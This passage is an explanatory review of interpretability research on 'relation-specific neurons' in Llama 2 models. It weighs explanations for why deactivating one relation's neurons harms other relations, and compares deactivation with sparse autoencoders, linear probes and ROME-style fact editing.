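Liu and colleagues looked for shared concepts more directly. They describe a relation as a link between two concepts. For example, the chief-executive relation links "company" to "CEO". If two relations overlap because they share a concept, neurons for that concept should appear on both relations' lists.

They sorted the dataset's facts by type of subject, which gave 11 concepts, including company, city, landmark, person, star and superhero. They then wrote prompts such as "Lincoln has a", using phrases like "has a" and "can" that belong to none of the dataset's relations. Each phrase appeared equally often among the positive and negative examples, so only the subject distinguished the two. They then followed the same procedure as for relations, which identified 3,000 *concept-specific neurons* for each concept.

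In the 13B model, most of the large overlaps between concepts and relations make sense. The company neurons overlap with those for the chief-executive relation, the landmark neurons with those for the continent relation, and the city neurons with those for the headquarters relation, whose answers are cities. Concepts without a matching relation, such as superhero, have no strong overlap with any relation's neurons.

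The person neurons are an exception, as they overlap little with the neurons for relations such as mother. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because "person" is too general a concept, but the ranking method could also explain it. Half of the 12 relations are about people and only two are about companies, so the method favours company neurons over person neurons, even if both are equally important to how the model works.

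The mix of relations can't fully explain this, because the 7B model was tested with the same mix and shows more widespread overlap between "person" and the relations about people. So the two models seem to differ in how they handle people.

The two models also differ on location. In the 7B model, the neurons for location-related concepts overlap mostly with those listed for the country relation. In the 13B model, the overlap is spread over the neurons listed for headquarters, continent and country. Liu and colleagues point out that this matches the deactivation results, because turning off the country neurons hurts other location relations only in the 13B model.

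The match is good for the 13B model but creates a problem for the 7B model. If most of the 7B model's location neurons are on the country list, turning off that list should hurt the continent relation, but accuracy on continents goes up. Turning off the constellation neurons does hurt the continent relation, although the location concepts aren't concentrated in that list. The researchers attribute this damage to an abstract notion of location, but their own concept experiment gives that explanation little support in the 7B model.

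To check that the concept neurons matter, Liu and colleagues turned off each concept's 3,000 neurons and tested the model on 100 randomly chosen prompts about that type of subject. For people, these included questions about Tom Hanks's father, Hilary Hahn's instrument and Thomas Mann's university. As a control, they turned off 3,000 random neurons.

Accuracy fell sharply for stars, superheroes and Pokémon. In the 13B model, it stayed stable for people and rose for presidents. The researchers think that knowledge about some concepts may be spread over many more than 3,000 neurons, so removing 3,000 has little effect, or that the removed neurons may hold knowledge the prompts didn't cover.

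If the relations about people damaged each other because they all rely on neurons for "person", turning those neurons off should have hurt questions about people in general. In the 13B model it didn't, so a shared concept of a person is a poor explanation for why turning off sport neurons hurts questions about position in that model. The star result fits the idea of shared neurons better. The prompts about stars were probably all constellation questions. If so, neurons selected without any mention of constellations are still important for naming them.

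Liu and colleagues also found that most selected neurons are on either a concept list or a relation list, not both, and concluded that the model represents concepts and relations largely separately. Some of this separation comes from the cut-off, since a neuron ranked 3,001st for a concept counts as unrelated to it. But if the conclusion holds, shared subject types can explain the damage only through the minority of neurons on both lists.

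The experiment doesn't test parenthood, because parenthood is a link between people and not a type of subject. To test it, one could select neurons by comparing sentences such as "She picked up her son from school" with similar sentences about friends or colleagues. The sentences should avoid the words "father" and "mother", so that the selection doesn't favor neurons for those words. If turning off the selected neurons hurt both the father and mother relations but left the other relations about people intact, a shared concept would be the best explanation.

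### Prior steps

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify a player's sport before it can infer her position. If it can't recall that Ju Yingzhi plays soccer, it can't infer that she is a midfielder. This would explain why deactivating the sport neurons hurts position recall but not the reverse, since the model can recall her sport without first identifying her position. They suggest something similar for countries and continents in the 13B model.

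If the model gets positions wrong only because it has lost the sport, the position relation should not lose a larger share of its accuracy than the sport relation does. For example, if turning off the sport neurons left the model with half of its correct answers about sports, it should keep at least about half of its correct answers about positions. It could keep more, since it might still represent the sport internally but fail to give it as an answer. The existing results include accuracy for both relations, but for different athletes, so only a large difference would count against this explanation.

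An interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how a language model recalls the sports of athletes whose names consist of two tokens, such as Michael Jordan. They isolated five feed-forward layers (layers 2 to 6) that combine the two parts of the name and determine whether the athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. On a filtered set of athletes, these layers alone gave the right sport 86% of the time. When the team trained simple classifiers to identify the sport from the model's internal vectors, accuracy rose fairly smoothly over the layers, with a clear increase between layers 4 and 5.

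That model therefore finds the sport while it processes the name. In prompts such as "Ju Yingzhi plays in the position of a?", the name comes first, so the sport could already be available when the model reaches "position".

Later work on a newer model suggests the same. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, studied what OLMo-3-7B associates with a subject before anyone asks a specific question. They put the subject's name into two neutral openings, such as "{} is best known for", had the model continue each one, and checked whether either continuation contained the answer to a particular question.

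| Relation | Share of subjects whose answer appears unprompted | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 69% | 318 |
| Country of a landmark | 56% | 836 |
| Constellation | 48% | 361 |
| Occupation | 25% | 821 |
| Headquarters | 23% | 674 |
| Father | 11% | 942 |
| Mother | 10% | 986 |

For most athletes, then, the model can recall the sport from the name alone, and for most landmarks it can recall the country. It would need to recall these facts first if it used the sport to find an athlete's position and the country to find a landmark's continent.

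But the model may have the sport available without using it to infer the position. It could store both facts separately with the name, and the Google DeepMind team found some evidence for this. They tested nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan, replacing the output of each neuron in layers 2 to 6 with its average, one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact was usually a poor predictor of its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the year the NBA drafted him and a year he played in the Olympics. If several of these facts depended on first working out his sport, the neurons involved in that step should have affected all of them. The team warns, however, that self-repair could make such single-neuron results hard to interpret.

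The location of the neurons is also a slight problem, because Llama 2's relation-specific neurons are mostly in the middle layers, while the lookup of the sport in the DeepMind experiment happened early. If Llama 2 works similarly, turning off the sport neurons might leave the lookup intact and only disrupt what the model does with the result.

The damage could also be one-way even if the model doesn't infer the position from the sport. Popovič and Färber point to recent work in which the contributions of several mechanisms add up to produce the answer. The sport neurons might make all soccer words more likely, including "midfielder", while other neurons link the name directly to the position. Removing the sport neurons would then take away some of the support for "midfielder".

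Adding the sport to the prompt would test whether the model fails because it lacks that information. With the sport neurons off, the model would get "Ju Yingzhi, a soccer player, plays in the position of a? Answer:". The intact model should get the same prompts, because naming the sport also makes guessing easier. If the damaged model recovered almost to the level of the intact one, losing the sport would be the likely cause. If it still performed much worse, the sport neurons must do something else for the position relation. A hint that isn't about sport, such as the athlete's nationality, would show whether any extra information has the same effect.

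It would also help to ask the damaged model for the sport of each of the 50 athletes whose positions it has to name. The model should lose the position mainly for athletes whose sport it has also lost. The original test can't show whether this happens, because its sport and position questions are about different people.

A missing step is a much less plausible explanation for other pairs of relations. Naming Demi Moore's mother doesn't require identifying her father, and knowing which constellation a star is in doesn't help identify the continent the Elbe is on.

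### Limited capacity

Liu and colleagues argue that some neurons must serve more than one relation, because a model has a limited number of neurons and the number of possible relations is vast. They make a similar argument about the improvements, which are more common in the 7B model, perhaps because it has less capacity to separate relations. They didn't measure this capacity in either model.

Interpretability researchers call this kind of sharing *superposition*. A model represents more features than it has neurons by using a pattern of activity across several neurons for each feature. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, such as whether a question is about someone's mother.

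Suppose a model has only two neurons but needs three features, for questions about constellations, mothers and headquarters. It could use these patterns:

- constellation: (1, 0)
- mother: (−0.5, 0.87)
- headquarters: (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers read a feature's strength by multiplying each neuron's output by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the results. If only the mother feature is active, its reading is $(-0.5)^2 + 0.87^2 \approx 1$, and the other two readings are each about −0.5. The model can tell the three features apart as long as it ignores negative readings.

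Now set the first neuron to zero:

| Active features | Reading | Intact | First neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | Constellation | 1 | 0 |
| Mother | Mother | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mother and constellation | Mother | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Mother and constellation | Constellation | 0.5 | 0 |

Turning off the neuron removes the constellation feature completely, because that feature used only that neuron. It also weakens the mother feature when that feature is active alone, although mothers and constellations are unrelated. But if a question about a mother also activates the constellation feature by mistake, turning off the neuron removes this competitor. In this example, doing so strengthens the mother reading whenever the constellation feature is more than half as active as the mother feature.

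The main advantage of this explanation is that the same shared neuron can therefore cause both harm and improvement. In the 7B model, deactivating the neurons for some unrelated relations improves accuracy on mothers. If those improvements aren't noise, this explanation accounts for them more easily than the others do.

Two random patterns across the 11,008 hidden units of one layer in the 7B model typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the example. With so little overlap, one stray feature would hardly affect another, so a noticeable change in accuracy would have to come from many features at once, or from patterns that overlap much more than random ones.

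The DeepMind team found a neuron that responded to apparently unrelated things. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes and helped the model produce the right sport. Replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss (a measure of error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links" in Wikipedia text. The team didn't investigate these other responses in detail, so it isn't clear whether the model uses them.

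The baseball neuron also shows how turning off a neuron could improve some answers even if the model has enough capacity. It makes "baseball" more likely and "football" less likely, so turning it off might help the model answer correctly about some football players because the two answers compete.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) cites research by Lecomte and colleagues showing that neurons can have several uses even when a model has no need to save space. Finding shared neurons therefore doesn't by itself show that limited capacity caused the sharing.

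The comparison between the two Llama models is hard to interpret. Deactivating 3,000 neurons mostly causes less damage to other relations, and fewer improvements, in the 13B model. This is what we would expect if the larger model had more spare capacity, but 3,000 neurons are also a smaller share of it. Limited capacity is also consistent with the different patterns of damage in the two models, because the random starting weights should partly determine which unrelated features share neurons. But for the same reason, an unrelated pair shouldn't keep turning up in separately trained models. If deactivating the neurons for constellations really does hurt recall of continents in both models, arbitrary sharing is an unlikely cause.

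Researchers could test whether limited capacity is responsible by training small models of several sizes on the same text, with several random starts for each size, and turning off the same share of neurons in each model. If it is, turning off one relation's neurons should damage unrelated relations less in larger models, and the pairs of relations affected should differ between random starts. Damage caused by a shared concept, a prior step or similar wording should mostly affect the same pairs every time.

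### Shared wording

Shared wording in the prompts could also explain the damage. Some neurons on a relation's list may respond only to words in its template, and turning them off could also disrupt another relation whose prompts use the same words. This is an inference from the study's design, and Liu and colleagues don't discuss it as a cause of the damage.

Ait Hou and Hwa show that word forms can have a large effect on which neurons are active. They compared feed-forward neuron activity between paired sentences for 407 words in nine models, including Llama 2 13B. In some pairs, the same word had two different meanings, such as "bank" for a financial institution and for the side of a river. In others, two different words had the same meaning.

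In every model, sharing a word made the neurons' activity more similar than sharing a meaning did. In the 70B version of Llama 2, for example, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. To put such gaps in proportion, Ait Hou and Hwa divide them by the full range of similarity:

$$R_{lex} = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{both the same} - \text{neither the same}}$$

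The result for that model was 0.45, where any value above zero means that word form contributes more than meaning. In GPT-2, the value fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across its layers, so the effect weakened but didn't disappear.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that some of what researchers count as superposition is a response to a shared word. Shared wording could also explain some of the overlap between Llama 2's relation lists. The father and mother prompts both end in "is named?", the instrument, sport and position prompts all contain "plays", and the headquarters and country prompts end in "in the city of?" and "in the country of?".

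One of the two templates for the position relation, "In their sport, Ju Yingzhi plays as a?", contains the word "sport". A neuron that responds only to this word would be active on every sport prompt and about half of the position prompts. With 100 positive and 400 negative examples, it would score about 0.85 for the sport relation and about 0.44 for the position relation, so it would probably get onto the sport list but not the position list.

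Turning off the neurons on the sport list would then disrupt some of the position questions, but turning off those on the position list wouldn't disrupt the sport questions in the same way, because the only sport template doesn't contain the word "position". Shared wording can therefore produce the same one-way damage that Liu and colleagues explain with a prior step.

The two explanations differ in which questions the model should get wrong. If the word "sport" is responsible, deactivating the neurons should mostly hurt accuracy on questions that begin with "In their sport", and affect "Ju Yingzhi plays in the position of a?" much less. If the model can no longer retrieve the athlete's sport, accuracy should fall on both versions. The researchers could check this without new experiments if they saved the model's answers to both templates.

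Shared wording explains the constellation results less well. The constellation prompt ends in "is part of the constellation named?", so it shares the word "named" with the father and mother prompts. If shared wording caused the damage, turning off the constellation neurons should hurt those two relations more than the continent relation, whose prompt is "Elbe is on the continent of?". Liu and colleagues mention only the damage to continents. Shared wording also can't explain by itself why turning off the country neurons damages other location relations in one model and not the other, since both models got the same prompts.

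A neuron can also respond to a word without having much effect on the answer. Ait Hou and Hwa found neurons that respond to a word in the same way whatever it means. Replacing their outputs with averages usually changed the model's predictions less than doing so for neurons that distinguish between meanings. The difference was three- to fivefold in the smaller models, but only 1.2- to 2.1-fold in models with 12 or 13 billion parameters. Neurons that respond to template words might therefore account for a larger share of the overlap between lists than of the damage. But these experiments changed only a few dozen neurons at a single word. Llama 2 may use a word like "sport" to identify what the question is about, so losing the neurons that respond to it could have a larger effect.

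Turning off neurons selected with English prompts also lowers accuracy in German, Spanish and French, which counts against the simplest version of the shared-wording explanation. The German question about Ronald Reagan's father uses "Vater" and "heißt", so turning off a neuron that recognizes only the English words "father" and "named" shouldn't affect the answer. At least some of the selected neurons must respond to more than English spelling, unless turning them off damages the model generally.

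But those tests measured damage to the relation whose neurons were off, while shared wording is supposed to explain damage to *other* relations. One could test that by turning off the English sport neurons and asking in French about players' positions. One of the French templates, "Ju Yingzhi évolue au poste de", contains neither "sport" nor the usual French verb for playing. If the model still got worse at naming positions, and turning off random neurons didn't have the same effect, shared English wording couldn't be the reason.

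### The expected kind of answer

Differently worded prompts can have the same kind of answer. Questions about chief executives, fathers and mothers are all answered with a person's name, so the model may use some of the same neurons to prepare that name. Liu and colleagues link the overlap between the lists of neurons for chief executives and fathers to this shared type of answer. It is a further inference that deactivating these shared neurons causes the damage to other relations.

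Christ and colleagues' results fit this account about as well as they fit the shared-concepts explanation. The properties their decoders had in common, such as gender and country, were also the kinds of answer the relations require.

This explanation could also account for one of the improvements. The chief-executive and headquarters prompts both name a company, but one asks for a person and the other for a city. If the chief-executive neurons make people's names more likely, turning them off could make it easier for the model to answer with a city. If so, the wrong answers that disappear should often be people's names rather than other cities.

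Knowing the kind of answer probably helps more when few answers are possible. Rohweder and colleagues found that linear decoders did better than expected on continents, where each answer in their data applied to 189 landmarks on average, and worse than expected on fathers, mothers and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer. A guess among the continents has a fair chance of being right, but knowing that the answer is a person's name hardly helps to identify Ronald Reagan's father. Losing neurons for the kind of answer could therefore do a lot of harm for continents, while fathers and mothers would also depend on much more specific information.

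The selection method isn't well suited to finding such neurons, however, because averaging over all tokens gives little weight to the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer.

Yes-or-no questions would separate the effect of the answer type from the effect of the relation itself. One could turn off the father neurons and ask, "Is Virginia King the mother of Demi Moore?", with false names in half the questions. The intact model would have to do clearly better than chance for the test to work. If turning off the father neurons still lowered accuracy, the loss couldn't come from neurons that prepare the model to give a person's name, because the answer is "yes" or "no". Questions about companies and landmarks in the same format would show whether the damaged model had become worse at yes-or-no questions in general.

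## Tests with other neuron selections, sparse features, probes and edits

Nearly all the evidence for spillover in Llama 2 depends on one method of choosing neurons, ranking them by average precision and taking the top 3,000. If a different method produced a different pattern of damage, the pattern seen so far would partly reflect the ranking. Some of the original researchers have since re-examined their method, and other groups have looked for relations inside language models without relying on single neurons.

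### A re-examination by some of the original researchers

Hirlimann, Yvon and Schütze, who worked on the 2025 study, wrote *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* with a new co-author, Gerstner, for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026. They know the method's weak points well, but their paper isn't an independent replication. The abstract gives their conclusions without naming the models or including any figures, so it doesn't show how large the effects are.

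They find that the number of relevant neurons varies across relations. The earlier results had suggested this, since the constellation relation was far more sensitive to small deactivations than the occupation relation. This variation is a problem for the versatility hypothesis. If only 200 neurons matter for constellations, the other 2,800 only fill out the list, and the continent relation might need some of them. Deactivating the whole list would then hurt both relations even if no neuron served both.

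To check this, one could deactivate only the 200 highest-ranked constellation neurons and test continents again. If the model still answered continent questions correctly but failed on constellation questions, the lower-ranked neurons probably caused the earlier harm to the continent relation.

The researchers also find that the choice of internal signal affects the results. The 2025 ranking used the output of each projection, averaged over the whole prompt. One could instead rank hidden units by the product of their gate and up signals, or look only at the last token. Each signal can give a different list of neurons from the same prompts, and so different overlap counts. The count of 297 neurons shared by the occupation and position relations depends on the ranking as well as on Llama 2. A spillover that appeared with several signals would be much better evidence about the model.

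They conclude that entanglement between relations is "structural rather than an artifact of subject overlap". This matters most for the father and mother relations. It rules out subject overlap as the explanation but leaves others possible, such as shared wording or a shared kind of answer.

### Cars and other products

In 2025, deactivating the 3,000 product neurons reduced accuracy on the product relation only moderately, though Liu and colleagues noted that the drop became noticeable when more neurons were deactivated. Hirlimann and colleagues argue that the effect was moderate because the category is too mixed, not simply because the method failed to locate the relation. When they targeted a narrower relation, which company makes a given car, the results were substantially stronger.

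Average precision helps explain why mixing matters. Suppose 40 of 100 positive product prompts are about cars and the rest are about software, phones and other things. A neuron that fires strongly on every car prompt and otherwise varies at random ranks those 40 prompts first but scatters the other 60 among the 400 negative prompts, so its average precision is about 0.59. If all the positive prompts were about cars and none of the negative prompts were, the same neuron would score 1.

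In the mixed relation, this neuron would rank below one that responds equally to all products and to one unrelated relation, and so scores about 0.73. The neurons the model needs for cars could therefore be well down the product list, which would also explain why deactivating more than 3,000 neurons did more damage.

But the narrower relation has only cars as subjects, so a neuron that merely responds to car names can also score 1, just as a neuron for star names can for constellations. Deactivating such neurons might disrupt the model's answers to any question about cars. To check, one could deactivate the car-company neurons and ask the model when a particular car first went on sale. If the model failed at that too, the neurons would probably represent cars rather than the link between a car and its maker.

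The 12 relations come from a dataset, and a model may group facts differently. For example, it might handle "father of" and "mother of" mostly as one relation, "parent of", with a separate signal for gender. Many of the 2,053 neurons on both lists would then serve one relation that the dataset lists as two. Whether to call those neurons versatile would depend on how one defines a relation.

### Groups of sparse features

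Some researchers avoid the problem of shared neurons by using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k \phi_k f_k$$

Each $f_k$ is a fixed direction, $\phi_k$ is the strength of that feature for the current token, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps most of the $\phi_k$ at zero. Researchers hope that each direction has one meaning, even if the neurons that contribute to it have several.

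In the earlier example of superposition, zeroing a single neuron removed the constellation feature but also weakened the mother feature. If an autoencoder had found the directions of both features, one could set the constellation feature to zero without weakening the mother feature.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. They kept the five most active features at each token and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt was correlated above 0.9. They then discarded features that were active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large body of text. The remaining features formed separate groups, which they called components. To test a component, they set all its features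 to zero.

When asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China component off, the most likely answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so the model still produced capitals but not the right one. With the capitals component off, the probability of "Beijing" fell to about 6%, and the other top answers included "China" and "Shanghai".

Deng and colleagues also replaced one relation with another by removing the first relation's component and amplifying the second's. The model then answered the substituted question in 93% of cases for country facts, 98% for translations, and 23% for changes to verbs, such as giving a synonym or the past tense. A successful swap is better evidence of what a component does than a loss of accuracy, because random damage is unlikely to make the model name China's currency when asked for the country's capital.

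Using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation lowered the success rate for country relations from 93% to 83%, so one feature can account for much of the effect, but not all.

They also measured spillover. Gemma had answered every question in the three tasks correctly beforehand, so any figure below 100% is a loss:

| Components removed | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
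|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Within a task, these figures exclude questions that overlap with the removed components. The model could still answer the remaining country questions after the components for one country and one kind of fact were removed. Accuracy fell to 83% for the three translation relations, which are very similar and share a few features. This fits the idea that removing features shared between relations hurts the other relations that use them.

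The verb components did the most harm, even to country facts, which have little to do with verbs. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that these components are less specific. However, they combined several components to represent each verb and each change, so they may also have removed more of the model. Removing equally large groups of random features would help separate the two explanations.

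The spillover from country facts is much smaller than some of the damage in Llama 2, but the procedure made this result more likely. Deng and colleagues began by discarding features that are active in many contexts, which are the most likely to serve several relations. In preliminary tests, removing such features made the output incoherent. They also chose the components by hand, and for country facts they preferred those whose removal changed the answers in an interpretable way. The experiment therefore shows that some parts of a model can be quite specific to a relation, but not how much the model shares between relations overall.

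Gemma's perfect starting accuracy also matters, because a correct answer that is much more probable than the alternatives can remain the top answer after some damage to the model. The margin is probably smaller for many of the Llama 2 facts, such as the names of celebrities' mothers.

Sparse features may not have a single meaning either. Some features for translation languages had descriptions about programming, and some for the word "beautiful" had descriptions about Scotland. Another language model wrote these descriptions, so they may be wrong, but Deng and colleagues think some features do have several meanings.

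### Smaller groups of neurons

Neurons may be a better unit of analysis than supporters of autoencoders argue. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. If so, researchers can follow a fairly small number of neurons to trace how a model produces an answer, without first training an autoencoder.

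*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes groups of only seven to nine neurons for adding a plural "-s", choosing between "there is" and "there are", and copying text from the prompt. The researchers kept different subsets of each group active and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. A group of nine has 512 subsets, so they could test every subset to see which neurons mattered, which would be impossible with a list of 3,000 neurons. But they tested each group only on prompts for which the whole group was already known to work. Recalling facts about thousands of people may also well need more neurons than grammar does.

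An experiment in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) complicates the idea of interference. The researchers selected neurons for the roles that words play in a sentence, such as who acted, when and where. They set these neurons' weights to zero, trained the model further on a task about roles and measured its score. Removing the neurons for time lowered the score for time by 2.4% to 4.9%, while removing those for location had almost no effect.

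In a medium-sized model, removing the neurons selected for the agent, the one who acts, raised the score for agents by 14.4%. An improvement after removal therefore doesn't have to mean that one category was interfering with another. However, the figure comes from a single training run, and the extra training could have reorganized the model around the missing neurons.

### What linear probes can detect

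Popovič and Färber trained their relation classifiers, called *linear probes*, on signals from three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and from Qwen3 4B. They ranked the signals by average precision, as the 2025 study did, and kept the top 3,000 for each relation, but did not deactivate anything.

Their sentences came from FewRel, a dataset of ordinary text labelled by relation, so they did not follow fixed templates like those in the Llama 2 experiments. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes were 90% to 91% accurate when they used the contributions of individual attention heads. Accuracy was 88% to 91% when the researchers first passed each head's contribution through the feed-forward layer, and 75% to 87% when the probes used the combined output of either the attention or the feed-forward layer. Separating the heads therefore affected accuracy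 more than the choice between attention and feed-forward signals.

Using more than 1,000 signals per relation improved probe accuracy only slightly. In the 8B model, accuracy rose from 84.0% with 200 signals to 89.7% with 1,000, 91.1% with 3,000 and 91.3% with 5,000. Accuracy did not change sharply at 3,000, though the number of signals a probe needs to identify a relation may differ from the number the model needs to recall its facts.

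When the probes had to choose among 16 relations, the results varied widely. The scores below are for the 8B model and combine precision and recall (the F1 score). The last column gives the number of distinct answers for each relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts:

| Relation | Probe score | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 99.2% | 88 |
| Position played | 84.6% | 408 |
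| Sport | 76.1% | 2,170 |
| Child | 47.6% | 1,216,423 |
| Mother | 46.5% | 371,609 |
| Spouse | 40.7% | 826,642 |
| Part of | 39.8% | 576,931 |

Probes tended to be less precise for relations with many possible answers and for those where Wikidata links the same two entities in several ways. A mother and her child, for example, typically have two links, one from each to the other. Popovič and Färber suggest that the model may represent several such links at once in overlapping directions, which would make them hard for a probe to separate.

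That would fit the large overlap between the father and mother neurons in Llama 2. But the evidence is a correlation across 16 relations, and relations with many possible answers often have multiple links too. Unlike the constellation relation, the family relations also have no characteristic wording in these sentences.

The researchers checked whether the probes were just relying on telltale words. Only 5% to 8% of the errors closely matched that pattern, so wording is probably not the main cause. In one error, a probe predicted sport instead of position for a sentence about Bob Bourne winning the Stanley Cup "as a centre". The two relations may be close inside the model, or the probe may have reacted to the mention of a hockey trophy.

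In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied four relations between words in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B: synonymy (same meaning), antonymy (opposite meaning), hypernymy (from "dog" to the broader "animal") and hyponymy (from "animal" to the narrower "dog"). They found the autoencoder features that a probe relied on, then changed those features to see whether the probe's prediction changed. It did so reliably only in Llama 3.1. Changing random features had less than a tenth of the effect, so the choice of features mattered.

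Hypernymy and hyponymy describe the same pair of words in opposite directions, but the tests gave different results for them. Adding hypernymy features was enough to produce a judgment of hypernymy, but removing them often failed to suppress it, which suggests that many features carry the same information. Hyponymy depended on a small set of features and was easier to disrupt. Reversing the two words lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points for hypernymy and by 24 to 29 for hyponymy.

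If shared neurons matter more for positions than for sports, a similar difference in redundancy could explain it. But Diera and Scherp measured a probe's predictions, which can change without changing what the model writes.

Probes can also succeed without detecting the relation itself. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), Diera and Scherp found antonymy the easiest relation to detect, but a simple baseline with one fixed vector per word did better on it than three language models. They concluded that the identity of the two words is an especially strong signal for antonymy. A probe might therefore recognize "hot" and "cold" as a familiar pair without detecting that they are opposites. Both studies found synonymy difficult.

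### Editing one fact and changing others

Researchers can also change a model's weights permanently in order to replace a fact. ROME, a widely used method, makes a *rank-one* edit to a feed-forward matrix. In the notation used earlier for the layer, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W + vu^{\top}$$

so the output for an input $h$ changes by $(h \cdot v)\,u$. The change is large for inputs that point in the direction of $v$ and zero for inputs at right angles to it. ROME chooses $v$ to match the input at the last token of the subject's name.

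*Relation Also Knows* reports that using ROME to change the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British may also make the model give British answers about his wife and his other relationships. The name comes first in "Marco Reus is a citizen of", so the input at "Reus" is the same as in a sentence that goes on to mention his wife, and the edit affects both.

To find out where a model processes the relation itself, the researchers added noise to the relation's words and then restored the original internal signals one at a time. In GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, restoring the signals at the relation's last token helped most. At that token, the feed-forward layers were active from early in the model until well past the middle. GPT-J and the 7B version of Llama 2 showed similar trends.

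They therefore moved the edit to that token, in a middle-to-late layer. An edit there can cause the opposite problem, changing other people's citizenship, so they added a constraint that makes subjects easier to distinguish at that point. Their method beat earlier ones by more than 30% on a measure of how well the subject's other facts survive, and remained competitive on the usual measures.

Unlike deactivation, the edit writes new information into the weights, so the wrong answers tend to relate to Britain. The edit also damages other facts about the same person, whereas spillover from deactivation lowers accuracy on questions about different subjects. An edit that changes the model's answer about Reus's wife is therefore not evidence that the neurons for citizenship also handle marriage.

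Still, the editing results suggest a test for Llama 2. Liu and colleagues zeroed neurons at every token, including those of the subject's name, so deactivating the sport neurons could damage the model's representation of an athlete before the model processes the word "position". One could deactivate these neurons only at the name in one run, and only at the words after it in another. If accuracy on positions fell mainly in the first run, the damage would be to the information the model retrieves about the athlete, and the neurons might have no role in processing the position relation itself.

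### What the methods can show

These approaches answer different questions, even when all of them use the word "relation":

| Method | Cause | Specificity | Shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivating 3,000 ranked neurons | The group affects the model's answers | Compared across 12 relations, with 50 facts each | Suggestive, because the neurons behind the spillover are unknown |
| Removing and swapping sparse features | Swaps produce predictable answers | Compared across three small tasks | Likely to be underestimated, because of the discarded features |
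| Linear probes | No intervention | Some relations are easier to tell apart | Overlap is one possible reason for errors |
| Changing the features a probe uses | The features affect the probe's verdict | Random features have little effect | Redundancy within a relation, not sharing between relations |
| Editing weights | The edit changes the model's answers | Compared across facts about one subject | Facts about a subject depend on a common representation |

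The most useful experiment for testing the versatility hypothesis would combine the first two methods. Researchers would look for sparse features for the same 12 relations, keep the widely active ones, and remove the features shared by two relations separately from the rest. A swap could then show whether the shared features contribute to both relations or only cause damage when removed.

No known study has repeated the full deactivation experiment in a model newer than Llama 2. Popovič and Färber come closest, since they applied the same ranking to Llama 3 and Qwen3, but their probes can't detect spillover. The experiments on Gemma 2 measured spillover, but with different units and far fewer facts.

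A replication looks feasible. Liu and colleagues released their code and data with the conference version of their study. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,048,576 feed-forward neurons by their definition, so a list of 3,000 would be 0.29% of the total, between the shares in the two Llama 2 models. Autoencoders exist for this model, so researchers could deactivate neurons and remove sparse features in the same network, using the same questions.
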